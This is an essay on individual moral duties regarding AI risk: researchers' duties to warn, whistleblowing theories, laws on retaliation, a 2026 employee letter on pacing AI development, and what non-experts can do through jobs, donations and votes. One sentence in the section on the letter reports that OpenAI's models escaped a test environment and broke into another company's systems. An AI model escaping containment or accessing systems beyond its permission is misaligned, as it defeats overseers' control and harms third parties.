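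The critic has the better argument on this point. How carefully a person should investigate depends on how much damage she could do and how easily she could find out about it. A chemist should read the warning on a bottle more carefully than a visitor to the laboratory, even if most visitors would ignore it. AI researchers can understand the arguments about risk better than almost anyone, and many of them work beside people who take those arguments seriously. By the Chinese account, Coxon at first felt that his job was much like other mathematical research and that he could leave philosophy and strategy to others. That attitude is understandable in a new employee, but it becomes harder to excuse the longer the employee keeps it.

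Disagreement is different from negligence. Someone who works on AI may have read the arguments carefully and concluded that the danger is small. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, so informed people evidently disagree a good deal with Hubinger. If this person is wrong, she may not be to blame. But her salary gives her an interest in her conclusion, so she has reason to check it with people who don't share that interest.

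Someone who takes the danger seriously and keeps working cannot plead ignorance. The Anthropic employee in the dispute believed that his work reduced the risk overall, but put the chance that it was a terrible mistake at about 25%. His defence has to be that the likely benefit justifies the chance of harm. If his work would do good of size B with a probability of 75% and harm of size H with a probability of 25%, its expected effect is positive only if H is less than three times B. If avoiding harm matters more than doing good, H has to be smaller still. He may have weighed this and been satisfied, but the people who would bear the harm had no say in his decision.

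## What technical skill and inside access add for AI researchers

An employee who thinks her AI company's work is dangerous can stop contributing to it by leaving. If she stays, she may be able to reduce the danger in ways that outsiders can't. That ability could come from her technical skill, her knowledge of a particular danger, or her authority to make decisions, and each of these supports a different duty. People often group these duties together as the responsibility of "experts" or "insiders".

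A walker who puts his foot through a rotten plank on a footbridge ought to warn the people behind him, even though he can't mend the bridge and has no right to close it. A carpenter could mend it if somebody told her, and the landowner could close the path in the meantime.

People in AI can have one of these abilities without the others. A university researcher may be as skilled as anyone in the industry but know nothing about the companies' unreleased systems. An office manager may learn from meeting minutes that a system failed a safety test, though she couldn't explain how the test works. A chief executive may be able to cancel a release without understanding the code.

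Technical skill supports a duty to do safety work, but it is usually a fairly weak reason for any particular person to do it, because the work takes years, other people have similar skills, and she might do as much good in another job. A duty to warn is harder to escape, because a warning may take only an afternoon and, if few people know about the danger, there may be nobody else to give it. Someone without technical training, such as an office manager, can still ask whether the board has seen a test result.

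Authority over a decision supports a duty to make it well, which includes finding out what it depends on. An executive who didn't understand a test result isn't excused if she could have asked somebody who did. Most employees also have a little authority over their own work, since they can refuse to do it. How much a refusal achieves depends on the company's procedures. A safety researcher's refusal may stop a release that needs her signature, but if the release needs only her report, the company can read the report and release the system anyway.

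Many safety researchers have the skill and access to discover a danger but can't stop a model's release. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position in January 1986, as an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The evening before the launch, he and his colleagues argued that cold weather might make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the seven astronauts died. Boisjoly's skill and knowledge required him to give that warning, but the duty to postpone the launch belonged to the people with the power to do so.

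### Why experts might owe more

Maria Hedlund and Erik Persson, who have also considered how citizens, companies and governments should share responsibility for AI, argue that AI experts have a larger forward-looking responsibility than others to guide AI in a safe and democratic direction. By "experts" they mean people with first-hand technical knowledge, such as researchers, programmers and engineers. They chose safety and democracy as goals because people in the future may have different values from ours, and can act on those values only if they are alive and able to make decisions together.

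Hedlund and Persson again assume that responsibility requires influence. Among people with influence, they assign more responsibility to those most able to bring about a good outcome and to those in the best position to do so. AI experts often meet both conditions, since they build the systems and governments ask for their advice.

"Position" here means being well placed to act, so it covers a bystander who sees someone fall as well as a minister drafting a law. This is much broader than authority. The 52 members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, for example, gave advice that was meant to shape EU law, but they couldn't pass laws themselves. Hedlund and Persson hold such advisers responsible for the quality of their recommendations and not for what politicians do with them, which seems right. Being well placed to advise supports a duty to advise well, but not a duty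 to legislate, which requires a different position.

They rely heavily on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued in 2009 that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. A scientist who advises on face masks in a pandemic could wrongly claim that masks work or that they don't, and either mistake could lead to deaths. Douglas thinks the scientist should consider how bad each mistake would be before deciding how much evidence to require, much as Barry recommends for deciding whether someone has contributed to a harm.

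Critics of this kind of view reply that scientists needn't choose. An expert on AI could say that she is 97% sure a system is safe and let elected officials decide whether that is enough. This seems better when possible, because the public has a right to a say in which risks to accept. Douglas thinks scientists can't avoid such judgements altogether, because they have to choose methods and interpret unclear results to reach any figure. She is probably right, but scientists can still tell officials which choices affected the figure most.

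Hedlund and Persson extend Douglas's account from scientists to other AI experts, whose knowledge is just as hard for outsiders to acquire. They also extend it from mistakes to harm caused by systems that work as intended. A search engine that learns from what people have looked at may show someone who distrusts vaccines more anti-vaccination pages. The programmer has made no error, but her work may leave people worse informed and make democratic debate harder.

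The second extension is much harder to defend on grounds of capacity. A programmer knows better than almost anyone what a recommendation system will show people, but she has no special knowledge of how they will vote after seeing it. A political scientist could probably predict that better. Her skill as a programmer therefore supports a duty to explain what the system does, but not, by itself, a duty to foresee its effects on a whole society.

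Hedlund and Persson argue that experts may have to acquire the knowledge they lack, including a general understanding of the society that will use their systems. They distinguish recklessness, in which a person knows about an unjustified risk and goes ahead, from negligence, in which she doesn't know about the risk but should. An expert who never considers side effects because her employer doesn't ask her to could be negligent. But experts only have to make a reasonable effort, and it might be enough for a programmer to show her design to a political scientist.

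When an expert says that nobody could have foreseen a harm, only another expert can tell whether that is true. Hedlund and Persson are uncomfortable with letting people escape responsibility by claiming that they could not foresee the consequences. Experts could write down before a release what they think could go wrong, so that a later claim of ignorance would be easier to test.

### From one programmer to a profession

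A programmer may write one small part of a system without knowing what the company will use it for. This is an example of what philosophers call the "problem of many hands", in which a group seems responsible for a result but no member had enough knowledge or control to be responsible alone. Hedlund and Persson conclude that it often makes more sense to expect AI experts as a profession to foresee side effects than to expect individual experts to do so. They define a group's knowledge as whatever its members would know if they shared their knowledge effectively.

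The condition about sharing matters because AI companies keep much of their research secret and require their employees to do the same. If experts at three companies have each noticed part of a danger but may not tell one another, the profession would know about the danger only if the rules were different, and that hypothetical knowledge isn't enough to make it able to act.

AI research also lacks much of what makes medicine or law a profession. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no professional body can strike off a researcher for ignoring a danger. In Stephanie Collins's view, a group this loosely organised can't have duties, though its members can have a duty to organise. So it seems better to say that AI researchers have a duty to build a body that could collect warnings, set standards and support members who refuse dangerous work. A researcher could begin to fulfil this duty,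 unlike one held by the whole profession, by talking to colleagues.

Hedlund and Persson's worry about adding to the power of the most able applies here too. Programmers who try to make systems ethical have to decide which values to build in, but their ability to make a difference doesn't give them the right to decide what that difference should be. Hedlund and Persson propose that experts be as informative as possible, by explaining how the technology works and pointing out side effects that others might miss.

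This limits the worry about democracy quite well for warnings, because an accurate warning usually gives other people more control. It works less well for refusals. If the only twenty people who can build a system refuse, they in effect decide for everyone. That may be justified if the system is likely to kill people, but it would be troubling if they merely disliked a policy that voters had chosen.

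### How experts assign responsibility

People who influence AI seem to agree that influence brings responsibility. *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2025) reports interviews with people at research institutes, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and campaigning organisations. Their views differed, but influence emerged as an important basis for assigning responsibility, and several of them thought about responsibility in terms of concrete measures. Because these people were chosen for their influence, they were accepting a principle that places responsibility on them. Such interviews can show how people reason, but not how common each view is.

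*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey. It was a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and each member rated only the risks they knew about.

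For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Companies that develop general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI who may not use it themselves mostly received 2 or 3, though the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

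At least one expert objected to placing responsibility so far from the user. In a comment about discrimination, this expert compared developers with knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if they were more responsible for stabbings than the people who commit them. Another expert thought social media was a better comparison, because individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

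The ratings can't show that ability creates duty, even though the actors with the most ability were rated most responsible. Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating of responsibility, which they defined as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address a risk), capability (whether it had the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it caused or contributed to the harm). An expert could therefore have given a developer a 5 because it ought to act, because it could act, or because it was creating the problem.

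Even a perfect match between high ratings and high ability wouldn't show that people think ability creates a duty to act, because ability was already part of what the experts were rating. To test that, researchers would have to ask about ability and duty separately, or describe two companies that differed only in ability and see whether their ratings differed. The team acknowledges that it didn't separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be pivotal.

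The study also provides little evidence about individual employees, because it rated organisations. A company can be primarily responsible for a risk even when most of its employees can do almost nothing about it. Only nine panellists, 4% of those who gave their type of employer, worked for leading AI companies, so the panel mostly assigned responsibility to other people. The researchers regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a dispute about values, which more data would not settle.

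A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compared the experts' ratings with what large companies say in public. It examined documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and counted a risk as acknowledged if a company recognised that it existed or was relevant. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%.

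Companies that the experts had judged more responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk of AI systems acting against human goals. Companies in more vulnerable industries were more likely to mention a risk, by about seven percentage points for each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale. One explanation Saeri and colleagues consider is that companies report what threatens their own finances and neglect harms to other people.

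These results are only modest evidence that companies neglect their duties, because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The sample also included only companies that were publicly listed in December 2025, so it left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which may write more about misalignment. But if many companies do leave the most serious risks out of their public documents, employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders about them.

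### When an employee should go public

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known account of when employees should report their employer to the public. He thought it is permissible if three conditions are met:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior about it.
3. If that achieved nothing, she has tried everything else available inside the company, including the board.

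Going public becomes a duty for a researcher only if she meets two more conditions. She must have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial person that she is right. She must also have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change and that the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

De George therefore makes ability a condition of the duty. An engineer who is sure that a system is dangerous but can't prove it may speak out, but doesn't have to. This is attractive because people who report their employers often lose their careers, and it seems harsh to demand that when it would achieve nothing. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had unusually good evidence. She copied internal documents before she left, and in 2021 she told the US Senate and the European Parliament that the company knew its recommendation systems were doing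 harm and had misled the public. She had worked in a group that tried to reduce such harms, and decided to leave after the company dissolved it. She lost whatever influence she had over the product when she resigned, but she still knew enough to warn the public.

One objection is that the last condition rewards companies for frightening their staff. If a company makes going public more dangerous, the chance of success is less likely to justify the risk, so fewer of its employees have a duty to do it. This is a real problem for the theory, though perhaps not a decisive one. A gang of muggers can also make it too dangerous for a passer-by to help a victim, and nobody blames the passer-by. The company, however, has done a further wrong by making it too dangerous for its employees to do what would otherwise be their duty.

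The condition that employees exhaust every option inside the company also suits AI badly if the danger is imminent. An employee who learns on Monday that her company will release a dangerous system on Friday has no time for several rounds of meetings. De George allows exceptions in urgent cases, and the employee may be able to raise the matter with her manager and a regulator on the same day.

In 1996 Michael Davis observed that people who go public seldom prevent the harm they report. Boisjoly, for example, described the argument about the seals to the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, after the astronauts had died. Davis proposed that the duty to go public comes from complicity rather than from preventing harm. On his account, a person has to reveal serious wrongdoing if she learned of it through her work and justifiably believes that her work will contribute to it if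 she keeps quiet.

The two theories have different implications for AI employees. Consider a researcher who trains a dangerous model and is certain that nobody will listen to her. On De George's view she has no duty to go public, but on Davis's she may well have one. An office manager who could stop the release with a phone call, but whose work contributes nothing to it, seems to have a duty on De George's view but not on Davis's. Davis's theory explains why silence feels worse for people who help to build a system. But De George's seems better for deciding what to do about a future catastrophe. The office manager should obviously make the call, and the main reason to reveal a future catastrophe is that somebody might still prevent it.

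Both duties can also conflict with promises of confidentiality. These promises matter because a detailed account of a flaw could help someone exploit it, and because companies need to discuss problems in private. But an employee can usually describe a danger to a regulator without publishing the details. It is very hard to believe that signing a contract could free her from any duty to tell someone about a serious threat to people's lives.

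### Confidentiality and retaliation

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported this that May, the company said it would not enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies called for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

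A California law in force since January 2026 deals with part of this problem. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and the company need not have broken any other law. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company.

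The law has two important gaps. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people within the company, but not to newspapers. It also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, even though a duty to warn depends on what a person knows. An engineer who discovers a danger while making a model faster might not be covered, and an office manager who learns of one almost certainly isn't.

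Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches. They extend to a wider range of workers, including contractors and job applicants, and sometimes to people who go to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger. But they cover only reports of legal breaches, so they may not help someone who reports a danger that the AI Act permits.

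Saeri and colleagues note that developers of the most powerful AI models must report serious incidents to the authorities in the European Union and California, but that most other large companies have nowhere to report AI risks in confidence. A company's duty to report doesn't help an employee who thinks her company is hiding something, but if she is right, it gives her a clearer breach to complain about.

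No law can remove all the risk. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to judge whether an employer has retaliated. Winning such a case may take years, and other companies may quietly decide not to hire the employee.

Fear of retaliation can make a danger much more likely to go unreported, even when many people know about it. Suppose ten employees know about a serious fault, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 11%. If a few well-known dismissals lower each person's chance to 5%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 60%. For any one of the ten, the chance that the other nine all stay silent rises from 13% to 63%. Retaliation therefore makes each employee's report more important, as well as riskier to make.

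### The letter of July 2026

A company can punish one employee much more easily than a thousand. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that had 1,171 signatures in one version and more in later ones. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

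The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considered this one of the statement's strengths, because people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take.

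Calling it an employees' letter is slightly misleading, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. A signature may be nearly all a junior engineer can contribute to national policy, but Amodei has authority over Anthropic, so signing does very little to fulfil his duty. The letter's point that no company can safely slow down alone is a partial defence, but he can still decide what Anthropic tests, publishes and delays.

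Signing also turned out to carry little risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment and Google had not replied. A signature that an employer welcomes is weak evidence of what the signatory would sacrifice, but other people can still learn from it what she believes. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

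On 5 August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published detailed but tentative ideas for regulation within the United States, which other countries could later join, in *How to pace the US frontier*. They had spent most of a week on the ideas and hoped to have something firmer in a few months. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down deliberately until safety research could catch up. He and other company leaders made commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

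Schulman had hoped that companies would start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. By November, lawyers were advising companies on this problem, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). An employee who says that her company could simply agree with its rivals to slow down may therefore be overestimating what it can do without the government's help.

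Many people also object that China would overtake a slower United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. But it concedes that "nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like".

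The international part had made little visible progress by mid-November. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), American and Chinese officials had discussed in September an emergency system for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but it wasn't yet operating. They planned to discuss safety warnings and testing methods at a summit that week. Even a working system would only report incidents, whereas the employees had asked for the means to control the pace of development.

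It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems, which would have alarmed politicians anyway. Amodei had signed the letter, so his later essay is poor evidence that his employees persuaded him. At most, it seems clear that people who wanted to regulate AI could now point to over a thousand insiders who shared some of their concerns.

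### What employees could do together

Employees have sometimes achieved more by making demands of their employer. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back. He returned within five days.

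In both cases, the employees asked for something their employer could grant at once, and many of them were hard to replace. The 2026 signatories asked a government to help create something that didn't exist, and did not say what they would do if it refused. But neither success shows that employees can easily make AI safer. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, who were defending the value of their shares as well as their chief executive.

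Still, these cases make it hard for an AI company's technical staff to say that they have no power over it. One engineer who refuses to work on a system until the company fixes a fault may achieve nothing and lose her job. If half the research staff refuse, the company probably can't finish the system. An engineer therefore has some reason to find out whether others would join her before concluding that she can do nothing. Organising a refusal may be riskier, though, than signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed.

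Older studies suggest that many practitioners do feel powerless. In a study published in 2020, Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, who accepted some responsibility but felt they worked within limits set by more powerful organisations. They also thought that users, and systems that changed after release, were partly beyond their control. In a study published in 2023, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because their jobs were insecure or their organisations had reasons not to listen.

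These studies are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the people in them didn't work at the companies that build the most advanced systems, and the second study deliberately looked beyond large technology companies. Leading AI researchers today are scarcer and much richer, so losing a job threatens them less. More recent evidence is less systematic, but New York Magazine's interviews with former employees suggest that wealth and scarcity don't guarantee influence.

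People can also feel powerless when they are not. Someone who wrongly thinks her colleagues are unconcerned will expect no support and may say nothing, and her silence will make them think she is unconcerned too. A whole team can be worried without anyone finding out. An engineer who stayed quiet for that reason before July 2026 can now look for colleagues in the list of signatories and ask them what they would be willing to do.

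## What people without technical skill can owe

Most people can't do AI research and don't work with anyone who does. If duties require ability, they have no duty to do the research, and the bookkeeper's case suggests that few people have a duty to spend years learning how. But they may still have a duty to do something else about AI risk, because they can vote, give money and do many kinds of work that require no technical skill.

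Many people doubt that they have any influence. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that about six in ten American adults wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. A majority felt they had little or no control, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*.

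People who can't control how AI is used in their own lives may still be able to influence its development, though. A patient may be unable to stop her hospital using AI to read her scans, but she can help to elect someone who will regulate it. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times reports, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. A majority that large could probably change the law if its members voted on the issue and agreed on what they wanted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found agreement to some extent, since people generally wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. But in an earlier poll in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds thought that government policy would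 not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

### Jobs in policy, law and operations

80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* argues that some of the most important jobs in the field are non-technical. Its author, Avital, was a writer who assumed that AI safety needed only technical talent and money, and studied medieval history instead. Avital later realised that safety organisations also have to hire people, run events, raise funds and explain their work to outsiders, and that "none of this requires linear algebra". People were already arguing in 2022 that researchers get little done unless somebody else sets up their organisations, sorts out their visas and taxes, and cleans their offices.

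80,000 Hours helps people find such jobs, so it is not a neutral source, but job advertisements support its claim. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of advertisements for AI safety jobs. For leadership roles, employers most often wanted management experience combined with skill in operations, strategy or policy, and cared much less about research.

Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as finance, recruitment and contracts. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed what organisations had published about hiring over roughly three years. Organisations can usually recruit accountants and lawyers from any industry, but someone who manages a research programme needs to know the field. Experienced managers are especially scarce, and a good head of operations might allow an organisation to take on several more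 researchers. How much this reduces the danger from AI depends on what those researchers achieve. Operations jobs tend to pay less than technical ones.

Policy work requires knowledge of how government works. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees reported that many technically strong candidates didn't know which government agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that people learn much of this only by working in or near government. The interviews included few governance organisations, but Zurek found similar demands elsewhere. Many policy jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

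There is good evidence that policy work can affect AI companies, since some of them must now obey state laws that people drafted and negotiated. Two legislators who led such efforts, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, won seats in Congress in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). It is much harder to tell what any one adviser contributed. A grantmaker told Zurek that the results of policy work come slowly and are hard to interpret, so even experienced advocates often can't say which of their actions helped.

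### Whether organisations can take more people

Anyone who wants one of these jobs needs an employer. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on interviews with experienced professionals and people who hire, describes one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. At three hours each, those applications would have taken 2,010 hours, or about one person's working year. Another hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage, and one more good applicant for such a post adds very little.

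Yet the same article reports that posts stay empty for months. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations would rather leave a post unfilled than hire the wrong person, and many find it hard to judge experience from outside the field. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote in reply that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI work. A critic quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thinks the organisations are to blame because they lump all non-technical jobs together as "generalist" and can't define what they need.

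The shortage of experienced staff is a better reason for caution. Interviewees told MATS Research that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little guidance, and BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found the same in policy and communications as well as research. A volunteer who needs two hours of a manager's time for every hour of useful work makes the organisation less effective. She would help more by finishing a task that someone has asked for, such as preparing a set of accounts or summarising a bill.

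If the critic is right, organisations could employ more people than they do, and they ought to improve how they hire. But an applicant can't hire herself, so an employer's mistake can exclude her as completely as a lack of vacancies would. At most, she can have a duty to apply or to offer help. Applying can also be expensive. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026 (2026)* asks whether the system selects people who can afford long periods of uncertainty. Someone with the right skills but no savings may be unable to afford a career change, and it would be unfair to say she cares less than someone who can live for a year without a salary.

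### Persuading the public

Communicating about AI risk requires less permission from employers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety should become a broad popular movement that includes people outside the field ("normies"). For years the movement's leaders preferred private conversations with companies and policymakers, which left the public argument to industry lobbyists and angry populists. Politicians respond to organised voters, and most voters care more about jobs, surveillance and their children than about human extinction. The article proposes starting with those concerns, because people who fear that unaccountable companies will take their jobs may also come to fear that nobody will control the companies' systems.

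One of its interviewees is John Sherman, who had worked for decades in television and video and knew nothing about AI until he read an article about extinction risk. He now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to the public. His career also shows that even an experienced communicator can damage his own cause. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the companies' labs down. He said he regretted the language.

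Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks that the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects a movement that takes up everyone's concerns to drop the risk of extinction in favour of causes that attract more people.

Recent polling gives him some support. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans in October 2026 saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A movement that followed these priorities might spend little of its time on extinction. But a third of the population is a large constituency, and some policies address several worries at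 once. For example, requiring companies to let outsiders test their systems could reduce both hacking and the danger of losing control.

It is also unclear how much persuasion achieves. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
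| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in one year, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure stayed there through three more years of campaigning. New products and events seem to change minds more than advocates do. Still, concern might have fallen without the advocates, and the survey question is about daily life rather than catastrophe. An advocate may do more good by helping people who are already worried decide what to ask for than by trying to raise concern further.

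### Giving money

Giving money takes no special skill, although choosing where to give it does. Public First, a political group that favours stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, as NDTV Profit reports, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money worked better.

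Some of the spending achieved nothing, or the opposite of what the donors wanted. Alex Bores, who led the effort to regulate AI in New York, lost although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and its rival spent $8 million against him. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state regulations that the group's funders opposed.

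A $100 gift to Public First would have been about one part in 630,000 of its spending, while the same gift might pay for a noticeable share of the leaflets in a town election. Small donors may also be able to help projects that large funders can't. Zurek estimates that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which doesn't support whole categories of project. The field also has only 30 to 60 professional grantmakers, who don't have time to assess every promising proposal. A donor who knows a neglected project well could do a lot of good with a modest sum. But she should ask why nobody else has funded it, because several grantmakers may have looked at it and thought it harmful.

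### Votes and local campaigns

Votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems, are the clearest recent case of ordinary people restricting the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other reports give slightly different totals. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. A campaign group claimed that technology companies and their allies had outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to one.

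Barry Blankenship started a campaign in Trenton, Ohio, after companies proposed two data centres near his home. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), he says the results show people can beat money and big technology companies. He could get expert help from a statewide coalition of lawyers and ordinary residents, which worked with more than a dozen communities to write the ballot measures. In Piqua, voters also removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

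But effort doesn't guarantee success. *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) describes Michael Swartz's campaign in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people. His group needed 40 signatures and gathered 91 in three days, and he spent his own money on advertising. About three-quarters of the roughly 430 voters still rejected his proposal. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against it, and construction had begun less than a month after residents first heard of the project.

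These votes changed local law but may have had much less effect on AI development. WVXU reports that Ohio projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, and according to National Law Review, existing data centres should become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. Slower construction might give safety researchers more time, but companies can also build elsewhere, perhaps in places with weaker rules. Most of the voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. The results are strong evidence that people without technical skill can restrict AI companies, but only weak evidence that these restrictions have made AI systems safer.

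National laws are harder to win. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block it. But two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would now fear those voters more than the industry's money.

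Companies seem less responsive to outsiders than legislators are. After the Ohio votes, an industry group pledged transparency and investment in communities, but the pledge is voluntary. Transformer reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, and it is hard to see what that changed. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future when his employees objected. An outsider who wants to change a company's decision may do best to persuade an employee.

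### A nurse with two free hours a week

Suppose a nurse who works full-time and has two children believes AI could be very dangerous. She has about two free hours a week. She can't do safety research, but she can vote, write a letter or go to a meeting. She has to decide what to do with her two hours whether or not inability cancels duties.

On Singer's moderate principle, what she owes depends on how she would otherwise spend the two hours. If they are her only rest, she would sacrifice something morally significant by giving them up every week, so she has no duty to do it. She would give up almost nothing by spending twenty minutes on a letter when a local representative is undecided, so she probably ought to write it. If she usually spends the two hours watching television that she barely enjoys, she may owe more of that time to somebody, but not necessarily to people working on AI.

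Under Singer's strong principle, she would owe the two hours a week and probably more. She would also have to consider where those hours would do the most good. If she worked them as overtime at $45 an hour, she would earn $4,680 a year before tax, and giving that to a well-chosen charity might achieve more than volunteering for a campaign with no experience.

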